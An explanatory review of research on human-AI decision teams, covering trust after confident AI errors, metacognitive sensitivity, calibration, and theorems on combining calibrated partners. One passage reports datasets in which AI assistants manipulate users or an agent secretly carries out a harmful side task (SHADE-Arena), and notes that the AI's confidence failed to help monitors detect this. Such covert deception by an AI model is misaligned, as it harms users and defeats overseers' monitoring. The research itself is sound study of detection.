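Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bet as a measure of trust and the earnings as a measure of how well the person and the AI work together. The AI's confident mistakes lowered the average bet from 7 cents to 5. After the miscalibrated answers stopped, people who had seen confident mistakes earned 4.0 cents per question and people who had seen unconfident right answers earned 4.2, compared with 5.2 for people who had seen neither.

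They also report that people who saw the confident mistakes judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the undisturbed group. This gap probably overstates the lasting damage, because the 78% seems to include the 5 misleading cases. A further experiment varied the number of confident mistakes and shows more clearly what happened after them.

| Confident mistakes | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Earnings per question |
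| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 92% | 92% | 6.8 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 87% | 88% | 6.4 cents | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 84% | 82% | 5.9 cents | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | 86% | 90% | 5.3 cents | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | 80% | 86% | 5.5 cents | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | 72% | 84% | 5.8 cents | 2.9 cents |

After 5 mistakes, people eventually became almost as good as the undisturbed group at telling when the AI was right, although the figures fluctuate. They still bet less, which accounts for most of their lower earnings. This caution would matter less where a person only has to accept or reject an answer. After 7 or 9 mistakes, people's judgement was still noticeably worse at the end.

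This caution is hard to call irrational, because someone who has just watched an AI make five confident mistakes in a row has no way of knowing that the fault is gone. But people also became more cautious on questions the fault didn't affect. When the researchers mixed trivia and mathematics questions and made the AI confidently wrong on only one kind, people's bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other.

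### Why people learned in one experiment and not in another

The most obvious difference between *Learning to Trust* and the photograph experiments is the amount of feedback. People learning about the dots saw 50 outcomes, with feedback continuing until the end, while people judging photographs saw at most 10, all before the test began.

The dot AI's confidence was also far more informative than a real system's is likely to be. Its average confidence when right and when wrong lay four standard deviations apart on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to an AUROC2 of 0.998, compared with an average of 0.65 for the operators in the robot experiment. The so-called overconfident AI was right on about 1% of the answers it gave with 60% confidence, about 26% at 70% and about 95% at 80%. People therefore only had to find the point on the scale where the AI switched from nearly always wrong to nearly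 always right, rather than learn what each score meant. Someone who found that point could judge 97% of trials correctly. If an AI is right 65% of the time at one score and 75% at another, each outcome carries much less information, and learning should take far longer.

People in the dot experiment also had no judgement of their own to weigh. They only had to decide whether the AI was right, whereas a person using decision support has to decide whether it is more likely to be right than they are. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, worked out how much harder this makes the problem. They measure learning by regret, the total value a person loses compared with someone who used the best rule from the start. For yes-or-no decisions, they proved that whatever way of learning a person uses, there are tasks on which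 the regret after T decisions is at least proportional to

√(H × B × T)

where H is the number of levels of confidence the person can have in their own judgement and B is the number of levels the AI can report. The reason is that the best decision may differ for every combination of the two. With the dots there were 11 possible scores and nothing else to consider. Someone who also distinguishes five levels of their own confidence faces 55 combinations, and 50 trials don't even cover each of them once.

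The proof covers a worst case. The success of a model with just b and w suggests that people don't learn about each combination of their own confidence and the AI's separately, and the problem is easier when the chance of a "yes" rises steadily with both. But the proof also makes learning easier by assuming that people find out the truth after every decision.

The betting game resembled the dot experiment in most of these respects. Participants got feedback every time and had no relevant knowledge of their own, and on ordinary questions the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right (an AUROC2 of about 0.96). Unlike in the dot experiment, the pattern changed partway through. Together, the two experiments suggest that people can learn a stable bias quickly, and that a temporary fault leaves them warier than they need to be even after their judgement has mostly recovered.

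### Operators who learn outcomes late or never

Outside the laboratory, feedback is often slow or missing. A rescue operator who follows the AI's choice of robot may never find out how the other one would have performed. *Learning to Trust* acknowledges that learning would probably be harder in these conditions, and recent evidence suggests that people may hardly learn at all.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss difficult reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model from 2025. The researchers instructed the model to argue always for the right answer or always for the wrong one in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to versions of the experiment that differed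 in, among other things, whether students learned the right answer after each question.

With feedback, the previously helpful adviser talked students out of their right answer 67% of the time, and the previously unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. Some students received only a one-line hint instead of a conversation, which is closer to ordinary decision support. They followed the hint much less often, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, they followed the previously helpful adviser's hint 25% of the time and the previously unhelpful one's 6% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

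An earlier experiment in the same series suggests that people can notice a problem without correcting for it. Students who got no feedback still rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet in the last conversation they adopted the unhelpful adviser's answer 89% of the time and the helpful adviser's 90% of the time. Jones and colleagues varied the adviser's accuracy, not its stated confidence, and students had only four conversations to judge it. But an adviser that is always wrong should be much easier to detect than one whose confidence is ten points too high.

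When people don't find out whether decisions were right, they may judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), as described by Jones and colleagues, people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Agreement is a reasonable guide for people who are usually right, but someone who tends to make the same mistakes as the AI would treat those shared mistakes as evidence that the AI is reliable.

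People can learn from delayed feedback if it tells them whether a particular decision was right. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the example of doctors who start antibiotics before the laboratory has finished testing the infection, and find out later whether they chose correctly. Learning is harder when one outcome reflects many decisions. In Parakh and Feigh (2026), *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, 26 people played a naval game with two AI advisers, one for defence and one for attack. Each game involved up to seven linked decisions before the final score. The timing of the defence mattered most, and the defence adviser tended to send aircraft too early and all at once. But after a bad game, players often left their defence unchanged and delayed their attacks, which made less difference. With so few players this is only suggestive, but operators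 who learn how a mission went, without learning which advice was bad, could easily draw the same kind of wrong lesson.

Most research on human-AI teams can't show how much people would benefit from feedback. None of the 74 papers re-analysed in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* tested this directly, by giving feedback to some participants and withholding it from others.

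Even with perfect feedback, it takes roughly 100 cases to tell an AI that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. An operator who learns the outcome of only one case in twenty would need about 2,000 cases, and the developer may well have updated the AI by then. An organisation that pools the outcomes of many operators could find the problem much sooner. It would then have to decide whether to warn the operators or correct the scores, and the photograph experiment gives little reason to rely on a warning alone.

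## Is it enough that stated confidence matches accuracy on average?

Stated confidence that matches accuracy on average is not enough. An AI can be right on exactly 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence without indicating which 30% are wrong. Its confidence helps a person outperform the AI only if that confidence falls when the AI is likely to be wrong, and only on cases where the person would do better alone.

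Very different AIs can count as "calibrated". Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to some way of sorting cases into groups. An AI is calibrated if the confidence it gives an answer equals how often that answer is right within the group. An AI can meet this definition by repeating its overall average if all cases are in one group, but its confidence must equal the true probability every time if each case has its own group. The usual definition, which groups cases by stated confidence, allows anything between these extremes.

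Suppose an AI is right on 85% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, and half the cases are easy. It is calibrated if it reports 70% confidence on every case, and also if it reports 85% on easy cases and 55% on hard ones. A partner who is right on 60% of both kinds can improve on the AI's overall 70% accuracy only with the second version. They follow the AI when it reports 85%, answer alone when it reports 55%, and are right 72.5% of the time. A partner who is right on 50% of both kinds can't improve on the AI's accuracy with either version, because the AI is more accurate than they are even on hard cases.

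Agarwal and colleagues describe this difference in terms of spread: the more a calibrated AI knows, the more spread out its probabilities are.

### When should a person follow the AI?

Li and Steyvers show how much this spread helps, using a model based on signal detection theory, the study of how well people or machines can tell a signal from noise. Here the signal is that the AI's answer is right.

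As before, θ is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's. The model assumes that the person's stated confidence is accurate, so someone who reports 55% confidence is right 55% of the time.

It also assumes that the AI's confidence, converted to log-odds x, follows a bell curve with mean μ₁ when the AI is right and a lower mean μ₀ when it is wrong. Both curves have the same standard deviation σ, so the separation between them is

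d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

Before seeing the score, the person knows only that the AI is right with probability θ. A score m halfway between the two means is equally likely to come from a right or a wrong answer, so it changes nothing. Each standard deviation above m adds d to the log-odds that the AI is right, and each one below subtracts d:

logit P(right | x) = logit θ + d × (x − m) / σ

The person should follow the AI when this is higher than logit h, the log-odds of being right themselves. Setting the two equal gives the switch point:

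x* = m + (σ / d) × (logit h − logit θ)

Below x* the person answers alone. A more accurate AI lowers the switch point, and a more accurate person raises it.

The next step is to count what falls on each side. The share of the AI's right answers below the switch point is Φ(r), and the share of its wrong answers below it is Φ(r + d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

r = (logit h − logit θ) / d − d / 2

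The person takes over all cases below the switch point and is right on a share h of them. Above that point, the team is right whenever the AI is. The model's formula for team accuracy adds up the right answers on the two sides.

Suppose a person is right 55% of the time and an AI is right 66% of the time, with an AUROC2 of 0.89 (d = 1.73). Then r is −1.13, and 13% of the AI's right answers and 73% of its wrong ones fall below the switch point. Out of 100 cases, the person takes over about 33 and gets 18 of those right, where the AI would have got 8 or 9. The team is therefore right 76% of the time, compared with 66% for the AI alone.

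### Five AIs and 110 people

Li and Steyvers tested the model with 110 people. In each of 100 trials, participants watched coloured dots for three seconds and named the most common of four colours. They answered and rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their minds. They learned the right answer after each trial, so they had a chance to work out what the AI's confidence scores meant.

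The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five AIs. The predictions in the table are for a person who is right 55% of the time before getting advice, which was the average.

| AI accuracy | AUROC2 | Cases the person should take over | AI's accuracy on those | Predicted team accuracy | People before advice | People after advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 0.50 | None | – | 66% | 57% | 67% |
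| 66% | 0.76 | 29% | 39% | 71% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 33% | 26% | 76% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 34% | 7% | 82% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 46% | 6% | 77% | 57% | 78% |

Among the four AIs with the same accuracy, the more sensitive ones led to better final answers (p < 0.001). The team's margin over its better member also increased with sensitivity (AUROC2), and was about ten percentage points higher with the most sensitive AI than with the least sensitive.

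People whose AI gave uninformative confidence scores still improved on their first answers by ten points. They finished level with the AI, so they would have done just as well by copying it every time. People whose AI was equally accurate but more sensitive finished up to 11 points higher. As in the robot experiment, uninformative confidence reduced the benefit of having an AI but did not make people worse than they were alone.

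With 21 to 23 people per AI, each average is uncertain by a point or two in either direction, so each small gap between prediction and result means little on its own.

### A less accurate AI can be the better partner

The fifth AI was 11 points less accurate than the other four, yet its partners did as well as those of the most sensitive AI and better than those of the three less sensitive ones. All three of those advantages were statistically significant. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion scenario.

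The two middle columns of the table show how this works. The person should decide 29% of cases when working with the AI that has an AUROC2 of 0.76, but that AI is right on 39% of those cases, so the person raises accuracy on them by only 16 percentage points. With the fifth AI, the person should decide 46% of cases, and the AI is right on almost none of those. On the remaining cases, the fifth AI is right 96% of the time, compared with 77% for the other AI. The fifth AI makes more mistakes overall, but nearly all of them are in cases where the person knows to ignore it.

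The same trade is possible at more ordinary levels of sensitivity. By the formula, a person who is right 55% of the time would do about as well with a 58% accurate AI whose AUROC2 is 0.80 as with a 66% accurate AI whose AUROC2 is 0.65.

The experiment probably exaggerates how large the trade-off can be, because an AI that can separate its right and wrong answers as well as the fifth AI does could use the same information to answer better. The fifth AI's low-confidence answers are almost always wrong, although a random guess among four colours would be right a quarter of the time. If it named one of the other colours whenever its chance of being right fell below 25%, its accuracy would rise from 55% to about 67%.

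An AI that always picks the colour best supported by its evidence, and weighs that evidence correctly, is right at least 25% of the time at every level of confidence. If its overall accuracy is 55%, its AUROC2 can't exceed about 0.86, which it reaches by being certain on 40% of cases and guessing on the rest. A partner who is right 55% of the time would reach 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.55 = 73% with this AI, compared with the 71% predicted for the 66% accurate AI with an AUROC2 of 0.76. Giving up accuracy for a higher AUROC2 can therefore still improve the team's performance, but by less than the experiment suggests.

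It also requires a person who has something to add. Li and Steyvers note that someone performing at chance should always follow the AI, in which case only the AI's accuracy matters. (This holds for an AI that picks its likeliest answer. With their fifth AI, even a guess would beat the low-confidence answers.)

Sensitivity also matters less as the AI's accuracy advantage over the person grows. If the person's accuracy stays at 55% and the AUROC2 at 0.89, raising the AI's accuracy from 66% to 95% reduces the predicted gain over the AI alone from ten percentage points to about a third of a point, because the person can then improve on almost none of the AI's answers.

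Agarwal and colleagues estimate that something similar has already happened in fact-checking. Their participants worked with GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024, and the best division of labour clearly beat leaving everything to the AI. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

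Developers may not often have to choose between accuracy and sensitivity. Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of older open language models on a reading-comprehension test and found that the more accurate models tended to have higher AUROC2 (a correlation of 0.84). For 20 versions of image classifiers, the correlation was 0.90. The most accurate model will therefore often be a sensitive one too, though there were exceptions, including some Llama models with low accuracy and high sensitivity.

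### What the ideal partner leaves out

The person in the model knows exactly how likely they are to be right, knows what each of the AI's scores means, and always acts on the comparison between the two. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that nobody is like this and describe their results as an upper limit.

The simple version of the model used for the table gives the person the same confidence on every case, but real people are surer of some answers than others. Suppose someone is right on 80% of one half of the cases and 30% of the other, and knows which half is which. With a 66% accurate AI, they can keep their own answers on the first half and copy the AI on the second. They would then get 73% right overall, beating the AI even if its confidence is useless. Li and Steyvers have a fuller version of the model that averages over a range of human confidence. People in the experiment could also use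 the AI's low-confidence answers to rule out a colour, which neither version allows for.

The participants nevertheless fell further behind the prediction as the AI became more sensitive, by about two, three and four points for AUROC2s of 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99. Zonca and colleagues found a similar pattern in their moving-dots experiment. Two of the seven advisers matched the participant in accuracy and average confidence, but one adviser's confidence closely tracked whether it was right (a correlation of 0.7) and the other's didn't track it at all. The researchers calculated the best possible use of each piece of advice, given everything the participant had seen. Participants missed much of the accuracy this would have given them, especially with the better advisers.

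One reason was that people failed to apply what they knew about an adviser in general to the decision in front of them. Telling them the adviser's traits didn't fix this. People may therefore not make full use of good confidence scores, even after learning that the scores are good.

Overrating oneself matters too, but how much depends on the AI. Suppose the person who is right 55% of the time believes they are right 75% of the time, and so follows the AI only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

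| AUROC2 of a 66% accurate AI | Team accuracy if the person knows they are at 55% | Team accuracy if they think they are at 75% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.76 | 70.6% | 67.3% |
| 0.89 | 75.8% | 74.3% |
| 0.99 | 82.4% | 82.1% |

This mistake wipes out most of the team's advantage over the AI alone when the AI is the least sensitive one in the table, but it hardly matters with the most sensitive one, because few of that AI's answers have a middling chance of being right. Someone who took the scores literally would suffer the same losses with an underconfident AI that displays 55% when it is right 75% of the time, if its other scores were shifted equally far on the log-odds scale. Poor calibration therefore does the most harm when sensitivity is modest, as it was for the average robot operator.

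Knowing one's own limits seems to matter at work too. *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), an announcement from INFORMS, the publisher of *Management Science*, describes a study in which the workers AI helped most were less skilled but judged their own performance accurately.

Perhaps the model's most important simplification is that the person is equally accurate whether the AI is sure or unsure. In practice, a blurred image or an obscure question is often hard for both. If the person working with the AI whose AUROC2 is 0.89 is still right 55% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time on the cases the AI leaves to them, the team's accuracy drops from 76% to 71% and it loses half its advantage over the AI. The dot experiment largely avoided this problem because every animation had the same mix of colours, so none was designed to be harder than the others.

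Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested the model using real image classifiers and pictures of varying difficulty. They formed 4,000 virtual human-AI pairs and applied a rule that chose the answer of the partner more likely to be right, given their confidence. Predicted and actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.92. This suggests the model ranks teams well, but the correlation would also be high if it overestimated every team's accuracy by several points. Because a rule made all the choices, the study didn't measure how well people would use the confidence scores.

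### Why rescaling can't improve the ranking

If an AI's confidence scores are too high or too low, developers can adjust them. The usual methods learn a curve from past cases, which might turn every 90% into 75%, for example. The curve never slopes downwards, so an answer that had more confidence than another before the adjustment can't have less afterwards. AUROC2 depends only on the order of the scores, so a curve that always slopes upwards doesn't change it.

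The same thing happens in the signal-detection model. Suppose a developer multiplies every log-odds score by a positive number a and adds b. The distance between the two means grows by a factor of a, but so does the standard deviation, and d stays the same:

d = a(μ₁ − μ₀) / (aσ) = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

Rescaling the scores moves the switch point with them, so the same cases fall on each side of it. Rescaling therefore helps only people who took the old scores at face value.

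In a study by Xu and colleagues, the confidence of the AI, GPT-5-mini, had an AUROC2 of 0.804 on 191 questions. Two common kinds of rescaling each left it at 0.804. A third kind, which can merge neighbouring scores into ties, raised it to 0.809 and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.063 to 0.034.

To change how answers rank by confidence, a method must use information that isn't in the score. For example, if the AI were overconfident only about law, adjusting medical and legal questions separately would change the ranking. A single curve applied to all questions can't separate right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

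### A test across many kinds of question

Xu and colleagues tested whether confidence was useful on a much wider range of tasks than the coloured-dots task. They collected 1,886 questions from nine existing datasets, covering science, factual search, reading long texts, logic puzzles and spotting deceptive AI assistants. They asked GPT-5-mini each question 20 times, took its most common answer, and averaged the confidence it reported for that answer. They also had 420 people answer the questions, three to five per question.

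The researchers excluded one dataset on which the AI was almost perfect. They used 40% of the remaining questions to rescale the confidence scores and tune their selection rules, then tested the rules on the other 952. The people's majority answer was right on 49.9% of these test questions, and the AI was right on 68.9%.

The best rules for choosing between the two raised this to 69.3%, a gain of four correct answers out of 952. Three of the four came from factual searches and one from a graduate-level science question. The researchers acknowledge that the study had almost no chance of showing that such a small gain was real. The rules chose the AI's answer at least 93% of the time.

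The rescaling worked reasonably well. It cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.182 to 0.077 for the AI and from 0.158 to 0.038 for the people. On five of the eight datasets, the AI's accuracy roughly matched its confidence. But in some datasets the AI's confidence covered much the same range whether it was right or wrong.

The clearest case is the three deception datasets, which contain 306 conversations. People and GPT-5-mini judged whether an AI assistant in each conversation was behaving suspiciously, for instance by talking someone into clicking a harmful link or by moving money to the wrong account. GPT-5-mini was right 76.8% of the time. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring its confidence, about half of them rescaled, and none had an AUROC2 noticeably above the chance level of 0.5.

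One of these measures was the share of the 20 answers that agreed with the most common one. Rescaling reduced its ECE from 0.255 to 0.052 but left its AUROC2 at 0.514. The researchers had the separate answers for only 30 of the conversations, but a score available for all of them did no better, with an AUROC2 of 0.509. When scores contain no information about which answers are right, rescaling can make them accurate on average only by pulling them all towards the overall accuracy, here about 77%. The AI then reports nearly the same confidence every time.

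This is a loss because people and the AI detected different problems. In one dataset, people caught assistants that were trying to get personal information, while the AI caught suspicious links. In another, SHADE-Arena, an AI agent sometimes carried out a harmful task alongside its official one, and people and GPT-5-mini disagreed on about 60% of the conversations. Choosing well between them could have helped a lot, but the rules for combining the AI's answers with unaided people's answers didn't improve on the AI's score in any of the three datasets.

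The AI's confidence may be more informative on one of the three datasets than on the others. Xu and colleagues describe GPT-5-mini in one place as confidently wrong on SHADE-Arena, but in another as underconfident, with accuracy that rises with its confidence. They may be describing different versions of the scores. If the second description is right, the AI's confidence contains some information on SHADE-Arena that is lost when the three datasets are combined.

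Pooling datasets can also make confidence look more useful than it is. The AUROC2 of 0.80 comes from 191 questions on which the AI was unusually unsure, drawn from eight datasets of very different difficulty. Some of that figure may reflect lower confidence on the harder datasets, which helps a team only if people do better than the AI on those datasets, and they mostly didn't. On the 122 of these questions that the researchers kept for testing, the AI's accuracy fell to 37.7% and the accuracy of the people's majority answer fell to 35.2%. The AI's low confidence was justified, but handing all these questions to people would have made the team slightly less accurate.

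Helping people with these questions didn't solve the problem. In one version, they saw the AI's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI alone. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI had got right. People adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they had only a limited ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

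In another version, the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed to people only those where its confidence was below 80%. This helped with factual searches, where people could look up the missing pieces, but it failed on every deception question in the test. In SHADE-Arena, the AI's confidence was so high on nearly all the smaller questions that it passed on just 2.3% of them. The AI also chose the wrong questions. In another deception dataset, it turned a conversation with a manipulative gardening tutor into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was being manipulative.

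Xu and colleagues' results suggest that teams need better sensitivity, or information other than confidence, to beat their better member. The researchers themselves suggest that better calibration methods would help. They also propose looking inside the model for signs that it is confidently wrong, and choosing who should answer by the type of question. In the factual-search dataset, for example, all 12 questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only a single fact. The researchers noticed this by reading the questions afterwards, so a rule based on it would still need testing on new questions.

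## Why can two well-calibrated partners still do worse together?

Two well-calibrated partners can do worse together than either would alone because calibration describes each partner's answers on average, while a team has to act on a particular pair of answers. For example, the answers a person gives with 90% confidence may be right nine times in ten overall but wrong every time the AI disagrees. Peng and colleagues proved that any fixed rule for combining calibrated partners' answers can make the team do worse than either partner alone, except for rules that hardly combine the answers at all.

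### Thirty-five boxes

Suppose a warehouse wants to check whether its boxes are labelled correctly. Labels and contents can each be red or blue. A person sees only the label, and an AI scans only the contents. Each partner knows from experience how often boxes that look like this one are labelled correctly, and gives that figure as the probability that this box is.

| Boxes | Label | Contents | Person's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Truth | Answer under MCS |
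| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 | Red | Red | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Red | Blue | 0.9 | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Blue | Red | 0.4 | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Blue | Blue | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes | No |

The person gives 30 boxes a 0.9 probability of being correctly labelled, and 27 of them are. The person gives the other five a probability of 0.4, and two of them are. The person is therefore perfectly calibrated, and so is the AI, which has the same counts. If each answers "yes" above 0.5 and "no" below it, each is right on 30 of the 35 boxes.

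Maximum confidence slating (MCS) takes the more confident answer. A probability of 0.4 for yes is a probability of 0.6 for no, so in all six disagreements MCS chooses the yes given with 0.9 confidence over the no given with 0.6. The correct answer is no each time, so MCS is right on only 27 boxes, three fewer than either partner alone.

Poor metacognitive sensitivity isn't the cause, since each partner has an AUROC2 of 0.65, the same as the average operator in the robot experiment. MCS also did worse than both partners on Koriat's deceptive questions, but there people were confident in wrong answers. Here each partner's probability is exactly right given what that partner can see.

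The trouble is that the person's 0.9 is an average over two very different groups of boxes:

P(yes | person = 0.9, AI = 0.9) = 27/27 = 1

P(yes | person = 0.9, AI = 0.4) = 0/3 = 0

When a well-calibrated person reports 0.9 confidence, they are right 90% of the time on average. Their accuracy can still differ between cases where the AI agrees with them and cases where it disagrees. Once the team also looks at the AI's answer, the person's 0.9 may no longer be a calibrated probability.

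### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem covers yes-or-no questions where the aim is to be right as often as possible. Two or more partners each give a calibrated probability that the answer is yes. A "collaboration strategy" is any fixed function that turns those probabilities into a single yes or no, such as MCS or averaging the probabilities and rounding the result. A person who always weighs their own confidence against the AI's in the same way is also using a collaboration strategy.

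Peng and colleagues call a strategy reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate partner in every possible setting, which is a much lower bar than complementarity. They call a strategy non-collaborative if it always gives the same partner's answer, with two exceptions. When that partner reports exactly 0.5, the strategy may use either answer but must give the same one every time. When any partner reports exactly 0 or 1, the strategy may give any answer. They prove that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative.

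The proof takes a strategy that does not always follow one partner and builds a setting in which it does worse than all of them. For each partner there must be some combination of probabilities at which the strategy goes against that partner. MCS goes against the person, for instance, when the person reports 0.4 and the AI reports 0.9. Now make that combination a trap:

| Cases | Person | AI | Truth |
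| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | No |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | Yes |
| 27 | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |

Both partners are calibrated. The person is right on 30 of the 32 cases and the AI on 29. A strategy of answering yes to the combination of 0.4 and 0.9 gets the top row wrong, so it is right on at most 29 cases, which makes it less accurate than the person and no more accurate than the AI.

Swapping the two partners' roles gives another 32 cases in which MCS is less accurate than the AI and no better than the person. Across all 64 cases, each partner is right on 59 and MCS on 58. The partners stay calibrated because a probability that is correct in each set is also correct in the combined set. The same construction works for any strategy that sometimes goes against each partner, and for any number of partners.

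Two calibrated partners can achieve some teamwork only when one of them is certain. If a calibrated partner reports a probability of 1, the answer is always yes, whatever the other partner reports. One partner could therefore make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. A probability of 0.95 isn't enough, because the 5% of failures may be exactly the cases on which the partners disagree. Certainty is also hard to establish, since an AI that has been right on 300 "certain" answers in a row could still be wrong about 1% of the time.

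The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often real teams face such cases, and it doesn't rule out complementarity. It applies even to rules that use both partners' probabilities on every case. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) understates the theorem by describing it as a result about rules that use only each partner's overall accuracy.

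The theorem depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. If the team instead reports a probability and is scored by squared error, averaging the two partners' probabilities can never do worse than the worse partner. On the 35 boxes, averaging lowers the mean squared error from 0.111 to 0.101, although rounding the average raises the number of wrong answers from five to eight. The theorem also assumes a deterministic strategy. Tossing a coin to decide whom to follow is reliable too, but on average it can't beat the better partner. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens when questions have more than two possible answers.

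### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

A doctor may have talked to the patient, while the AI has only the scan. Information the AI lacks is a good reason to keep a person involved, but *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) showed that it can also make a calibrated AI hard to use.

One proof assumes that a rational person's decisions are monotone. For example, if a doctor would treat a patient when both the doctor and the AI are 70% confident that treatment will help, the doctor would also treat when both are 80% confident. It shows that there are settings in which the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence rises with the true probability of the outcome, but every monotone decision rule does worse than the best possible rule.

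Their proof includes a small example in which each partner has three levels of confidence. Each cell in the table shows how often the correct answer is yes, using 20% and 80% as example values. The six combinations of confidence levels that occur are equally common.

| | AI reports 40% | AI reports 50% | AI reports 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person's confidence low | 20% | – | – |
| Person's confidence medium | 20% | 80% | – |
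| Person's confidence high | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The average of each column equals what the AI reports, so the AI is calibrated. But when it reports 50%, the chance of a yes falls from 80% to 20% as the person becomes more confident. The best policy answers yes in the three 80% cells and no in the rest, and is right 80% of the time. No monotone policy can do this, because the answer would have to change from yes to no as the person's confidence rises from medium to high. The best monotone policy is right 70% of the time. That is still better than either partner alone, since each is right 60% of the time, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's result is milder than the no-free-lunch theorem. A sensible person gains from this AI, but only half as much as is possible.

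Human alignment is the condition that rules such reversals out. The AI's confidence b is aligned with the person's confidence h if a rise in either one, or both, never lowers the chance of a yes:

P(yes | h, b) ≤ P(yes | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

If this holds exactly, some monotone policy achieves the best possible accuracy. If no reversal is larger than α, some monotone policy comes within 2.5α of that accuracy. With reversals of up to two percentage points, that policy would therefore be at most five points less accurate than the best possible. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the combination of alignment and calibration human-aligned calibration.

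The 35 boxes violate alignment as badly as possible. For a blue label, when the AI's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the true chance of a yes falls from 100% to 0. One monotone rule, answering yes only when both partners report 0.9, is still right on 33 of the 35 boxes, but nobody could tell from the probabilities alone that they should use it. Even perfect alignment guarantees only that a good monotone rule exists, and the person still has to find it.

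One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which computer scientists first developed to make predictions fair to different groups of people. The AI has to be calibrated within each group, and here each group is the cases where the person has the same level of confidence. In the box example, this means correcting the AI's probabilities separately for boxes the person gives 0.9 and boxes the person gives 0.4. The AI would then report 1 whenever label and contents match and 0 whenever they don't, and would be right on all 35 boxes.

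If the AI is exactly calibrated at every level of the person's confidence, its confidence already reflects theirs, and the team can do no better than follow it. The person contributes their knowledge earlier, by stating their confidence before seeing the AI's.

### Does alignment help real people?

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first analyzed 15,063 predictions by 471 people from an earlier study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, which used the same four kinds of task as their exaggeration experiment. Whatever their initial confidence, people raised or lowered it in line with the AI's, which supports the assumption of monotone decisions. The researchers then used ROC AUC to measure how well each set of confidence scores separated yes cases from no cases. People with advice scored higher than the AI only on city pictures, the best-aligned task.

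Four tasks are too few to show that alignment was the reason, and the other tasks don't fit the pattern well. The census task had by far the worst alignment, with a largest reversal of 30 points, yet people with advice nearly matched the AI (79.9% against 80.0%). On paintings, the largest reversal was only six points, but people scored almost five points below the AI. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez themselves urge caution about the comparison because it doesn't vary alignment within a task.

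Their card game did vary it. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a randomly picked card would be red or black, and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's estimate and could change their guess. The AI was calibrated by design because it gave each estimate for two kinds of pile, one with somewhat more red cards than the estimate stated and one with fewer by the same amount.

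The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards people saw. For the low-alignment group, they rigged the selection so that piles with more red than the AI's estimate tended to show too few red cards, and piles with less red tended to show too many. As a result, among piles with the same estimate, the ones that looked redder were usually less red. A second group saw a fair selection, and a third saw cards rigged the opposite way, which exaggerated the true difference. A fourth group saw the same cards as the low-alignment group but used an AI that the researchers had multicalibrated with data from 302 other players.

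| Group (about 100 people each) | Largest reversal | Expected calibration error (ECE) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fair cards | 6 points | 0.055 |
| Cards exaggerate the difference | 10 points | 0.090 |
| Cards reverse the difference | 20 points | 0.036 |
| Cards reverse the difference, multicalibrated AI | 12 points | 0.033 |

The ECE gives no warning of poor alignment. Of the three groups with the original AI, the least aligned had the lowest ECE.

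Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez counted a guess as right if it named the more common colour in the pile. People whose first guess was wrong corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the low-alignment group. We can't credit all of this difference to alignment, because the groups saw different cards, so their wrong first guesses were about different piles, and the AI contradicted people's first guesses more often in the better-aligned groups.

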